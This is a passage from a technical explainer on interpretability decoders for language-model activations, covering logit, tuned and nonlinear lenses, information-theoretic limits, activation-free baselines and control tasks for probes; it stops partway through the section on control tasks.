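# Testing whether a learned decoder reads content from a language model's activations or supplies it

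## What a lens reads from an activation and what its decoder can add

To predict each piece of text, a large language model computes many intermediate results, each a list of a few thousand numbers. Nobody can tell what a list represents just by looking at it. Interpretability researchers call these lists activations and build decoders to make sense of them. A decoder is any function that takes an activation and returns something a person can read, such as a grammatical label, some likely words, or a sentence. A lens is a decoder that outputs a probability for every word in the model's vocabulary.

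Researchers have used lenses to find the depth at which a model arrives at its answer and to flag inputs that carry malicious instructions. Both uses assume that the words a lens returns come from the activation. But most lenses have their own weights, trained on data, so they can return the right word for reasons that have little to do with what the model had computed at that point.

### The residual stream

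A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector for each one in a table, the embedding. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves material between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the vector at each position separately. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

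hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ

Here hₗ is the activation at one position after layer l, and Fₗ is that layer's update, which depends on hₗ₋₁ and, through attention, on the activations at earlier positions. Each layer adds its update to the activation, so hₗ is the embedding plus the updates of layers 1 to l. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it.

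After the last layer, n, the model rescales the vector (normalization) and multiplies it by a matrix U, the unembedding, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

model output = softmax(U · norm(hₙ))

In Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, hₗ has 4,096 entries and U has about 128,000 rows.

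### Linear and nonlinear lenses

Every activation in the stream has the same length as the last one, so anyone can feed an early one to the final step. That is the logit lens, which dates from 2020:

logit lens = softmax(U · norm(hₗ))

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as setting all later layers' updates to zero, although the true output depends on hₗ + Fₗ₊₁ + … + Fₙ, the activation at layer l plus those updates. If the updates average to something far from zero, or if layers at different depths write the same content along different directions, the unembedding receives a kind of vector it never normally gets. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the overall token frequencies predicted by the logit lens differed from the model's own by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, a small and a large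 model from one family differed by 0.0068 bits.

The tuned lens repairs this with an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant:

tuned lens = softmax(U · norm(Aₗhₗ + cₗ))

Belrose and colleagues fit Aₗ and cₗ separately for each layer to match the model's final output as closely as possible. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* that the logit lens is the special case where Aₗ is the identity matrix and cₗ is zero. Affine lenses are still in use, and the same researchers trained 482 of them for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

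The Jacobian lens, also introduced in 2026, keeps this form but is not fitted to the model's predictions. Its matrix is the derivative of the final-layer activations with respect to hₗ, averaged over many prompts and positions. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the tuned lens estimates which token the model will predict next, while the Jacobian lens estimates which tokens the current activation pushes the model towards, at this position or a later one.

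A future-token lens predicts tokens beyond the next one from a single activation. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, illustrate it with the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", after which the model produces "New" and then "York". The lens has to get "York" out of the activation at "in". They built it in two ways:

direct form = softmax(G · hₗ)

indirect form = softmax(U · norm(B · hₗ))

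The matrix G maps an activation directly to vocabulary scores. The matrix B predicts the final-layer activation at the later position, and the model's own readout converts that prediction to vocabulary scores. These linear maps can still be large. For GPT-J, the model studied, which has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 50,400, G has about 206 million entries and B about 17 million. Each combination of layer and distance ahead needs its own matrix.

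Normalization and softmax are not linear functions, so strictly speaking none of these lenses is linear from end to end. The word refers to the part that somebody fits or computes, which in every case above is a single affine map. A nonlinear lens puts something richer there, either a whole transformer or a multilayer perceptron:

nonlinear lens = softmax(U · norm(W₂ · σ(W₁hₗ + c₁) + c₂))

σ is a nonlinear function, commonly relu, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Without σ, the product of W₂ and W₁ is just another matrix, so the two steps collapse into one affine map. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) makes this point about the perceptrons inside language models. Adding more matrices without a nonlinear function between them still produces a single affine map.

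A nonlinear decoder can represent more functions than a linear one, but it still has to learn the right function from limited data. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) compares the two on Llama 3.1 8B. The nonlinear decoder was a perceptron that narrowed the activation's 4,096 numbers to 256 and widened them again, with a smooth variant of ReLU in between. After a search through 18 settings, it reached an accuracy of 0.34, compared with 0.75 for the linear method. So a nonlinear decoder can miss content that is in the activation, as well as add content of its own.

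### Four sources of a correct readout

Suppose a lens at a middle layer returns "Paris", and "Paris" is the right answer. This could have happened in at least four ways.

The activation may already hold "Paris" in the form the model itself uses. Some component of the residual stream then gets a high score for "Paris" from the model's own unembedding, and the logit lens finds it without any training. But a word the lens finds may not come from the model's layers. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, whose output is the embedding multiplied by the unembedding. Such a model can still learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and every larger transformer contains the same direct path. A logit lens on the very first activation can therefore return "Obama" when the vector is only the embedding of "Barack". The association is stored in the studied model's embedding and unembedding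 tables, so the readout reflects something the model has learned, but nothing its layers have computed for this prompt.

A decoder can also use information in the activation to compute an answer that the model hasn't computed yet. For example, an activation might carry the numbers 3 and 4 before any layer has added them, and a decoder that has learned addition will return "7". The tuned lens's training encourages this by rewarding the model's final answer at every layer. Barez and colleagues report that it skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. The tuned lens is an affine map, which limits how much computation it can skip. A perceptron can skip more, and a transformer more still.

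A decoder can also supply facts stored in its own weights. If an activation identifies France and nothing else, a decoder trained to output capitals will learn a table of countries and capitals and return "Paris". Leaving a country out of the training data is one way to detect this. A decoder that has stored the capitals cannot produce "Lisbon" if Portugal was left out, whereas one that finds the capital in the activation, or has learned a general rule such as addition, can handle cases it has not seen. The test fails when the decoder is itself a language model, because its weights already stored the capitals before it was trained to decode. The survey by Barez and colleagues illustrates one such method, in which researchers insert an activation for "United Kingdom" into a second prompt and check whether the model gives "London" as the largest city. That answer does not show that "London"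 was in the activation, since the model could have supplied it.

Finally, the output may not depend on the activation. If Aₗ is zero in the tuned lens formula, the output is softmax(U · norm(cₗ)), the same distribution for every input. Such a distribution can still give some correct predictions because text is repetitive. Between 14 and 19 percent of the tokens that Pal and colleagues used to test their lenses were punctuation marks. A table of which token tends to follow which, used without any activations, correctly predicted the token after the next one 20.1 percent of the time.

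Actual readouts mix these sources, and a single accuracy figure combines their contributions. Working an answer out and looking it up also differ only by degree, since a large enough lookup table can match any rule on the cases it covers.

### The exclusive-or example

The second source, in which the decoder computes the answer itself, is the hardest to think about, so a small example helps. Suppose an activation h carries two bits, a and b, each 0 or 1, along two separate directions p and q, so that h = a·p + b·q. Bit a might record whether the sentence contains a negation, and bit b whether the verb is itself negative, as "deny" is. The decoder is asked for the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. For the sentence, this is roughly whether the two negatives cancel.

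A linear decoder computes a score w₁a + w₂b + c and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. To get all four cases right it would have to meet four conditions:

- c ≤ 0, so that it answers "no" when both bits are 0
- w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0, so that it answers "yes" when one bit is 1
- w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0, so that it answers "no" when both are 1

Adding the two conditions in the middle line gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, or w₁ + w₂ + c > −c. Since c is not positive, −c is at least zero, so w₁ + w₂ + c must be above zero, which contradicts the last condition. No choice of weights works, and a linear decoder can get at most three of the four cases right. Limits of this kind have been familiar since 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied which functions simple networks can represent.

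Two relu units are enough to remove the limit. The function relu(a+b) − 2·relu(a+b−1) is right every time:

| a | b | relu(a+b) | relu(a+b−1) | relu(a+b) − 2·relu(a+b−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose one model writes only two bits, a and b, into the stream, while a second model has a layer that also computes their exclusive-or and writes it along a third direction. A nonlinear decoder recovers the exclusive-or with 100 percent accuracy from both models, so its score doesn't show whether the model computed the exclusive-or. A linear decoder also scores 100 percent on the second model, but it scores at most 75 percent on the first if the four combinations of bits are equally common. If both bits are 1 in only one example out of a hundred, the linear rule "a or b" is right 99 percent of the time, and the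 difference between the two models' scores nearly vanishes.

Barez and colleagues would say that in the first model the answer is computable from the activation but not encoded in it. This seems like the right default, but there is a serious objection. The model's next layer contains a perceptron with thousands of units much like relu, and it could compute the answer in one step using only two of them. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) point out in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* that most transformations from one layer to the next in language models are nonlinear, so a linear decoder is a poor stand-in for what the next layer can do. Whether an activation "encodes" something therefore depends on what is reading it, and people who argue over the word often have different readers in mind.

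### The data-processing limit

Information theory seems to offer a way out of this. Write I(Y; Z) for the mutual information between Y and Z, the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces one's uncertainty about Y. For any property Y of the input, any activation h and any fixed decoder that receives only h,

I(Y; decoder output) ≤ I(Y; h)

The data-processing inequality implies that a decoder cannot add information about the input beyond what the activation holds, however large the decoder is or however long it is trained. But a correct answer from the decoder does not prove that the activation held that answer, because the decoder may have supplied it from what it learned in training.

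The inequality is true, but the conclusion does not help much, because mutual information does not count the knowledge a decoder brings from its own training. In the exclusive-or example, if the bits are independent coin flips, the answer carries one bit of information. The pair (a, b) determines the answer, so I(Y; h) is already one bit and the relu decoder adds nothing by this measure. Similarly, an activation that identifies France also carries full information about the capital, because the theory takes the correspondence between countries and capitals as given. The activation would "contain" the capital of France even if the model had never encountered the name Paris.

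*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates the same problem with an intercepted, encrypted message. The message has high mutual information, the standard measure, with the enemy's plans, even if the interceptor cannot decrypt it. The paper instead proposes a measure that counts only the information a restricted class of decoders can extract. Under this measure, the data-processing inequality fails, and computation such as decrypting the message can create usable information.

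A second reason the limit rarely binds is that activations preserve an enormous amount of information about the prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard transformers with random starting weights and ordinary training, two different prompts almost surely never produce the same activation at the last token. They also made about 5 billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts and found no two identical activations in any model or layer they tried. The closest pair after the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B lay only 0.001 apart, but that was still a thousand times their threshold for a collision. They then reconstructed 20-token prompts from the activations of GPT-2 Small with no errors, in 28 seconds on average. However, their method needs the activations at every position, and they had no efficient way to reconstruct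 a prompt from the last one alone, which is the situation a lens is in. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) observes that the same problem has a unique answer that is difficult to compute.

If an activation uniquely identifies the whole prompt, it carries full information about every property that the prompt determines, such as the number of commas, the seventh letter, or the legal status of whatever the prompt describes. Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation loses nothing about the input, a flexible enough probe (a decoder that outputs a label) can learn any task it is trained on, given enough labelled examples.

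In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) showed that, assuming no two activations are identical, the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018, hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. They also argued that one should always use the most accurate probe available, because any probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information and a better probe gives a tighter bound. From this standpoint, finding linguistic structure in the activation is no different from learning the task.

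That is correct given what Pimentel and colleagues set out to measure, but their own experiments show that the quantity reveals little about a model. They compared BERT's activations with fastText, a fixed table of word vectors that ignores context, on tagging parts of speech in eleven languages. In theory, BERT's activations cannot contain less information about the tag than fastText's vectors. Yet their probes found more information in BERT in only five of the eleven languages, and in Turkish the remaining uncertainty about the tag was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText. The information was still in BERT's activations, but the probes could not extract it with the data they had. Pimentel and colleagues took this as a reason to study ease of extraction. Several of them soon argued more bluntly in *Pareto Probing* (2020) that we learn about the sentence and nothing about the representation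 when we optimize a probe purely for performance.

### Decoding from the retina

Neuroscientists encountered this problem first and call it "decoding from the retina". Everything a person recognizes by sight has to pass through the retina, so a powerful enough decoder attached to the retina could detect that the person is looking at a chair, but nobody concludes from this that the retina recognizes chairs. Ivanova and colleagues apply the argument to neural networks. When each stage receives its input only from the stage before, the data-processing inequality implies that anything decodable from a late stage is also decodable from an earlier one.

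In a transformer, this holds for the activations at all positions taken together. It may not hold at a single position, because attention can bring in information from other positions between layers. If more can be decoded at that position in a later layer, that may only mean the information has arrived there. In both cases, a very strong decoder is poorly suited to finding where a model computes something. With unlimited capacity and data, it would do as well on the first layer as on the twentieth, provided the first layer already had access to the relevant words.

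### Three questions about a readout

Much of the disagreement over decoders goes away once people say what they want to know. Ivanova and colleagues list several goals for this kind of research, three of which matter for a lens.

One question is whether the activation contains the information at all. Any decoder can be used to test this, though stronger ones are better. Success on fresh data is good evidence once we have ruled out that the decoder produced its output without using the activation. The answer is almost always yes for anything the prompt determines, so the question is uninteresting for most language-model activations. It is more interesting when a yes would itself be a problem, such as when stored activations might expose private text.

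Testing whether information is in an easily read form requires a decoder limited to what a particular reader can compute, whether that reader is a single matrix or the layers that follow. In the exclusive-or example, a linear reader cannot recover the information, but a reader with two ReLU units can. Most claims that a model "represents" something at a given layer are claims that it is easy to read there, usually made without specifying the reader.

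No decoder, linear or otherwise, can show whether the model uses the content it decodes, because decoding leaves the model's computation unchanged. Testing this requires changing the activation and observing what the model does. Ivanova and colleagues cite an experiment in which probes recovered a property that the experimenters had inserted at random into half of the inputs, even though it was irrelevant to the task. Pettyjohn and colleagues found in 2026 that the parts of a model where their lenses showed a behavior most clearly were not always the parts where changing the activation affected that behavior most.

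## Choosing the decoder and checking what it says without the activation

A decoder's form and its training target both limit how much it can add to an activation. The form determines which rules the decoder can represent, and the target determines which of those rules training favors. Even so, a decoder can still score well with output that has nothing to do with the activation. Measuring this requires a separate comparison with predictors that aren't given the activation, which is also the check that takes the least work.

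### Parameters and capacity

GPT-J has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 50,400. For a lens on one of its layers, the number of trained parameters can range from about four thousand to over two hundred million:

| Trained part | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Constant only | 4,096 |
| Diagonal map (one scale per entry) and constant | 8,192 |
| Rank-64 correction to the identity, and constant | 528,384 |
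| Perceptron with 256 hidden units | 2,101,504 |
| Full affine map | 16,781,312 |
| Perceptron with 16,384 hidden units | 134,238,208 |
| Direct map to the vocabulary | 206,438,400 |

All but the last feed their result into the model's own unembedding, which stays frozen and adds nothing to the count.

Among decoders of the same form, more parameters mean more capacity, but this doesn't hold across different forms. The smaller perceptron has an eighth as many parameters as the affine map, yet it can compute the exclusive-or of two bits, which the affine map cannot. The affine map, however, can pass on all 4,096 dimensions of the activation, while the perceptron has to reduce them to 256. It is therefore hard to tell from parameter count alone whether a decoder could have worked out its answer.

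The direct map is so large because it gives every token its own 4,096 weights, which it must learn from examples of that token. A lens that goes through the frozen unembedding can return a word absent from its training data, because the unembedding already has a row for it. Belrose and colleagues report that training a new unembedding took considerably more steps and larger batches than training an affine map, and often ended with worse predictions.

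### Low-rank and shared translators

Pettyjohn and colleagues ran into the cost of full affine maps when they wanted lenses at 482 points in Llama 3.3 70B. That model has a width of 8,192, so each map would need about 67 million parameters and the whole set about 32 billion, nearly half as many as the model itself. Their design, OmniLens, keeps the identity and trains a narrow correction to it:

OmniLens = softmax(U · norm((I + k·RS)hₗ + cₗ))

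The matrix S reduces the activation to r numbers, R expands them back to full width, and k is a fixed scale. Each trained map, called a translator, has 2dr + d parameters, where d is the activation's width. At r = 64 that is about 1.1 million parameters per lens, or half a billion for all 482. The same formula applies to the residual stream and to the outputs of attention and perceptron layers, but each point has its own trained weights.

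To test how restricting a lens's rank affects its output, they trained lenses of different ranks on GPT-2 Small and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between each lens's output and the model's final output. KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. A full-rank lens averaged 0.543 over the 12 layers. Rank 64 gave 0.600 with a sixth of the parameters, and rank 8 gave 0.799 with a fiftieth.

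These results give reason to be wary of single words read off a lens. At rank 384, the low-rank lens has as many parameters as the full-rank lens and about the same divergence, 0.539, so the two are about equally good by the training objective. But they agreed on the top word at only 79 percent of positions, averaged over layers, which means that about one readout in five depends on which lens the researcher trained.

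A lens trained at low rank also differs from a full-rank lens cut down to the same rank. When Pettyjohn and colleagues cut a trained full-rank map down to rank 64, its divergence at the final layer rose by 54 percent. A lens trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7 percent of the full-rank lens. Two quite different matrices can produce nearly the same output on the activations that actually occur. For someone who wants a small decoder, training one at that size is therefore a better choice than shrinking a large one.

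Low rank leaves little room for a large table of memorized facts, since everything the lens adds, apart from the constant cₗ, has to pass through 64 numbers. Low rank doesn't limit cₗ, which keeps its full width.

Using one set of weights in several places also limits capacity. Belrose and colleagues applied lenses trained for one layer of Pythia 12B to other layers and found only a modest loss at nearby ones. They also applied lenses trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On web text, the transferred lenses diverged from Vicuna's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than lenses trained on Vicuna, and on a set of chat conversations they found no significant difference. Reusing a lens makes comparisons between models cleaner, because a change in the readout cannot come from retraining the lens.

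### The training target

A lens can learn to predict the token that actually came next in the training text, or it can learn to match the model's own output. Write p for the model's output distribution at some position and q for the lens's distribution there. The two losses are:

true-token loss = average of −log q(next token)

tuned lens loss = average of D(p‖q), with D(p‖q) = Σᵥ p(v) · log(p(v)/q(v))

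D is the KL divergence, and the sum is over every token v in the vocabulary. With base-2 logarithms, both losses are in bits.

Belrose and colleagues initialize each map to the identity and train for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, or about 66 million tokens. This procedure has hardly changed since. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses the same number of steps and tokens, and writes the translator as h + Wh + b, with W and b starting at zero. It also includes a useful test of the code, which checks that the lens reproduces the logit lens exactly when W and b are left at zero.

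Belrose and colleagues argue that training a lens to match the model's output removes any incentive to learn "extra information over and above what the model has learned". This is right about one kind of extra information, namely knowledge that the final layer lacks. Suppose a model wrongly continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney". A lens trained on real text lowers its loss by answering "Canberra", and it can learn to do so from any activation that identifies Australia. A lens trained on the model's output would not lower its loss with that answer, because the model gives "Canberra" little probability.

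Training a lens to match the output distribution p does not stop it from learning to do the later layers' work, because p is computed after all of them have run. If layer 20 looks up the capital of France, a lens at layer 10 lowers its loss by storing the same lookup in its own weights, and the loss does not distinguish this from finding "Paris" in the activation. Only the form of the lens limits how much of this work it can learn, which is why even affine lenses tend to give the final answer early.

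Nor does it keep out the average of the model's output. Let p̄ be that average over all positions, and let q be any constant distribution. Then

average of D(p‖q) = average of D(p‖p̄) + D(p̄‖q)

The first term on the right doesn't involve q, and the second is zero when q equals p̄. So the best constant is the model's average output, and a lens can learn it without using the activation.

The gain from doing so can be large. A lens's loss is never smaller than the divergence between its average output and the model's. For the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, that divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, and always outputting p̄ reduces it to zero. Belrose and colleagues cite the close match between the tuned lens's average output and the model's as an advantage of the tuned lens. This is an improvement, but a lens that returned p̄ for every input would match the model's average exactly.

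Shortcuts in the target can also cause problems. Pettyjohn and colleagues tried computing the loss on only the model's 256 most likely tokens at each position. On GPT-2 Small this cut peak memory from 16.3 to 4.7 gigabytes and raised the final layer's divergence only from 0.043 to 0.054, though early layers did poorly. But this loss does nothing to lower the probability the decoder gives to tokens outside the 256. Someone looking for words that the model represents but is not about to produce would search among those tokens. A second version keeps the most likely tokens and adds a random sample of the rest, weighted so that training follows the full loss on average.

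### Strong and simple decoders

Researchers have disagreed for years about how strong a decoder should be. Pimentel and colleagues want the most accurate one available, because it gives the tightest lower bound on the information present. The bound holds because a decoder's loss is the uncertainty about the property Y that truly remains once the activation h is known, plus an error that is never negative. With H(Y) for the uncertainty beforehand,

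I(Y; h) ≥ H(Y) − decoder's loss

On this view, a decoder's weakness can only mislead, because a weak decoder may miss information that is in the activations. They also doubt that counting layers measures simplicity, since a perceptron with a single hidden layer can represent any function if that layer is wide enough.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the mathematics but reject the goal. Decrypting a message is useful even though it adds no information in the standard sense, and a language model does similar work on its input. On this view, the relevant quantity is how much a particular family of decoders can extract. Choosing linear decoders then amounts to hypothesizing that the model encodes the property linearly, and the experiment tests that hypothesis. Ivanova and colleagues add that the simpler the successful decoder, the more interesting the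 result, but they concede that nobody has shown systematically that simple decoders are better at finding what a model uses.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. People who prefer simple probes usually care about how easily information can be extracted, which Pimentel and colleagues also want the field to study. The choice of decoder depends mainly on what the experimenter wants to know. A strong decoder suits the question of whether information is present at all, and a restricted one suits the question of what a model has computed by a given layer.

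The choice of decoder also depends on the amount of data. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* bounds the error of an estimate from a finite sample, and the bound grows with the richness of the decoder family. With few examples, a strong decoder can overfit and do worse than a simple one.

The sensible default for a lens is an affine map, with a nonlinear lens trained on the same data for comparison. If both do equally well, there is no reason to use the nonlinear one. If the nonlinear lens does much better, it could be reading content that the model stores nonlinearly or computing the answer itself, and the loss is not enough to tell which.

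### Predicting without the activation

An activation-free baseline is a predictor that gets everything the decoder has except the activation under study. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* makes this comparison part of its definition:

usable information = lowest loss without the activation − lowest loss with it

Both minima are over the same family of decoders. The definition requires that any decoder in the family can be replaced by another in the family that gives the same output for every input. An affine lens meets this requirement, because setting Aₗ to zero leaves only the constant. OmniLens does not meet it at low rank, because the identity always passes the activation through, so its baseline has to be a separate model.

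The first baseline to run is a bias-only decoder, which has the same form as the lens but with Aₗ fixed at zero and only cₗ trained. For a lens that predicts real text, a table of token frequencies serves the same purpose. These baselines show how much of the score comes from some words being common.

A bigram table predicts from the current token. For a lens trained on the model's output, the table should store the model's average output after each token, which is the best possible prediction from that token alone. This baseline is hard to beat in early layers, where the activation often holds little besides the current token. It is also strong for predicting tokens further ahead, as the bigram figure for *Future Lens* showed. A lens that only ties with the table may still be reading the activation correctly, but its readouts require only the identity of one token, so they are not evidence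 of computation. An n-gram table does the same with several preceding tokens.

Another approach keeps the trained decoder but changes its input. Using a vector of zeros can mislead. Belrose and colleagues point out that activations may have a large, nearly constant value along some direction, which a decoder can use as a second bias. Zeros remove that constant, so performance may collapse even though the direction carried no information about the input. The mean activation preserves that constant and shows what the decoder returns for a typical activation with nothing specific in it. For a nonlinear decoder, though, the output for the mean activation is not the mean of the outputs, so it can be worse than the best constant and should not replace the bias-only decoder.

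Shuffling gives each example another example's activation. A trained decoder will then make confident predictions that fit the wrong example, and its loss can rise well above that of a constant prediction. This rise shows that the decoder depends on the activation, but its size overstates how much the activation improved the predictions. Retraining on shuffled activations is a fairer test. Activations and targets are then unrelated, so the decoder should do no better on fresh data than a constant prediction. If it does better, information has leaked, perhaps because the same documents appear in both the training and test sets. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds that randomizing the representations and randomizing the labels are equivalent controls, and recommends choosing probes with such a control rather than by their raw loss.

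A stricter variant shuffles activations only among examples with the same current token. The decoder can still use everything it learns from that token, but not the rest of the original context, so any remaining advantage of the true activations must come from that context.

Even a lens with no trained parts needs a baseline of this kind. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) studies adapters that turn image patches into vectors a language model can process, and reads those vectors with lenses. Using six images of dogs and six of cats, the test measured how often "dog" scored above "cat" on dog patches and subtracted how often it did so on cat patches. With the logit lens, "dog" scored above "cat" even on cat patches until about layer 45. Without the cat images, the early readings of "dog" on dog patches would have looked like recognition. After the subtraction, the logit lens's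 margin was weak and unstable before about layer 50, and fell to zero around layers 25 and 41 to 43. Twelve images is a small sample, but other tests can copy the design by including, for every word a lens is supposed to detect, inputs where that word would be wrong.

### The bias in early layers

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared the tuned lens with the logit lens and their own Jacobian lens on Claude models. In layers 0 to 33, about the first third of the model, the tuned lens and the logit lens almost never agreed on the top word, although the directions they assign to each word were closely aligned, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9.

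When Gurnee and colleagues removed the constant cₗ from the tuned lens, the divergence between the two lenses fell to nearly zero. The matrix Aₗ was therefore close to the identity in these layers, and the tuned lens's advantage in predicting the model's output came from the constant alone. They conclude that the tuned lens does not use its input there.

That last step goes slightly too far. With Aₗ equal to the identity, the tuned lens becomes

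softmax(U · norm(hₗ + cₗ))

and the activation is still in the formula. Belrose and colleagues had written down this very expression as a halfway step between the logit lens and the tuned lens. What the finding establishes is that the improvement over the logit lens is the same constant for every input. How far the final readout still varies with the input depends on the size of cₗ compared with hₗ, because a large constant dominates the sum before normalization. Training cₗ with Aₗ fixed at zero would answer this directly. If that lens had the same loss, the activation would be contributing nothing.

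A matrix might also stay near the identity because, under the usual recipe, it starts there and trains for only 250 steps. A longer run would show whether the early layers contain nothing an affine map can extract or the map just needed more training. In either case, a tuned lens's good loss in early layers is not evidence that the model has begun to form a prediction.

This matters for a well-known claim about how language models use their layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied published tuned lenses to four models and looked at the top-ranked token at each layer. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, this was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75 percent of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the model's final output. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models begin with a guess based on word frequency and refine it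 using context.

A lens that falls back on its trained constant would produce much the same pattern even if the model made no guesses. It would return frequent words where it can read little from the activations and rarer ones where it can read more. The logit lens, which has no trained constant, shows the opposite in early layers, with frequent tokens in the minority. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's well-documented failure in early layers, which is plausible, but it leaves the tuned lens as the only evidence that the model guesses.

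They considered whether the lens might be responsible and ran two checks. In the first, they found that the tuned lens gives frequent tokens the same average probability as the model's final layer does, but a lens that always returned p̄ would too. In the second, they retrained the lens with the influence of the word "the" on the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still very often the top prediction in early layers. This is better evidence because it makes it less likely that the loss simply favors common words. However, how a lens with constant output would respond to the same change depends on the details of the masking, and neither check included a lens with only a bias.

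Their figures show that some of the early readout depends on the input, because a constant lens would return the same token every time, and so one of the top ten in 100 percent of cases. It is still unclear how much of the supposed guess comes from the model rather than the lens. Training one bias-only lens per layer would do much to settle this.

### Bits gained over the best baseline

Once the baselines are in place, the number to report for each layer is

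gain = loss of the best activation-free baseline − loss of the decoder

with both losses in bits and measured on the same fresh text. Software usually gives losses in natural-logarithm units, and dividing by 0.693 converts them to bits. Accuracy is a poorer measure here, because it only registers a change when the top word changes.

The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at some layer the logit lens has a loss of 9.0 bits, a trained constant 4.2, a bigram table 3.1 and the tuned lens 2.8. The tuned lens is then 6.2 bits better than the logit lens, 1.4 bits better than the constant and 0.3 bits better than the bigram table. Only the 0.3 bits require anything from the activation beyond the current token, so a comparison with the logit lens alone would overstate how much hidden content the tuned lens reads.

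The choice of baseline changes real results just as much. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with two baselines that use only the word itself. One used fastText's pretrained vectors, and the other learned a vector for each word from the labeled data. For parts of speech in English, BERT's gain was 0.41 bits over the learned vectors and 0.16 bits over fastText. In Turkish, BERT was 0.52 bits better than the learned vectors but 0.13 bits worse than fastText, so a comparison with the learned vectors alone would have shown a large gain.

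The true gain cannot be negative here, so the minus sign in Turkish comes from the predictors' own errors:

measured gain = true gain + baseline's error − decoder's error

The decoder and the baseline need the same data and the same amount of tuning, because the decoder's gain over the baseline will look too large if the baseline is undertrained and too small if the decoder is. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 models for each estimate and kept the one that did best on validation data.

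Subtraction has a further weakness when the baseline and the activation contain different information. For example, an activation might record a word's part of speech only when it is unusual for that word, such as "love" used as a noun in a text where it is mostly a verb. Because most words are not ambiguous, a decoder on this activation does worse than a table listing each word's usual part of speech. The gain is therefore negative, even though the activation holds exactly the information the table lacks.

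Hewitt and colleagues solve this by giving the baseline's input to both predictors. One decoder receives the baseline's vector joined to the activation, and the other receives the baseline's vector joined to zeros:

conditional gain = loss(baseline, zeros) − loss(baseline, activation)

The activation then only has to supply what is missing. They tested the method on ELMo, a 2018 language model with one layer of plain word vectors and two layers that use context. For parts of speech, ordinary subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second, which suggests that the information fades with depth. The conditional gains were 0.22 and 0.20, a smaller drop, so much of the apparent loss was in information the word vectors already provided. In the 12-layer RoBERTa, part-of-speech information that the word vectors lacked also survived into much deeper layers than ordinary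 subtraction had indicated.

The same method works for a lens. The baseline's vector can be the current token's embedding, and the conditional gain is then the number of bits the activation adds beyond that token. The method requires two trained decoders per layer, but it doesn't penalize a late layer for no longer carrying a word that is already in the prompt.

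## Control tasks and selectivity

An activation-free baseline shows how much a decoder gains from the activation, but not what it uses the activation for. The decoder might use it only to identify the current word, then return an answer it memorized for that word during training. For example, it would label "the" as an article every time and score well without finding any information about grammar in the model's activations. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a decoder can memorize this way.

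### Building a control task

A control task has the same inputs and the same possible answers as the real task, but the answers are random. The main example is part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text that annotators labeled by hand with 45 tags. Hewitt and Liang build its control task as follows:

1. List every word type in the text, meaning every distinct word, however often it occurs.
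2. Draw one tag at random for each word type, independently of the others. The draws follow the real frequencies of the tags, so common tags stay common.
3. Give every occurrence of a word the tag drawn for it, whatever the context.
4. Train the same kind of decoder on the same activations with the new tags, and measure its accuracy on fresh text.

If the control task randomly assigns "run" the label "adverb", the word keeps that label in both "they run" and "a long run". The studied model cannot have learned the label, because it was assigned after the model's training, and the context doesn't help predict it. The decoder has to recognize "run" from the activation and store "adverb" in its own weights.

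Some tasks need a different kind of random answer. In dependency edge prediction, the decoder must point to the word that each word grammatically depends on, so the number of possible answers varies with sentence length. The control task for this randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word, or to the last word.

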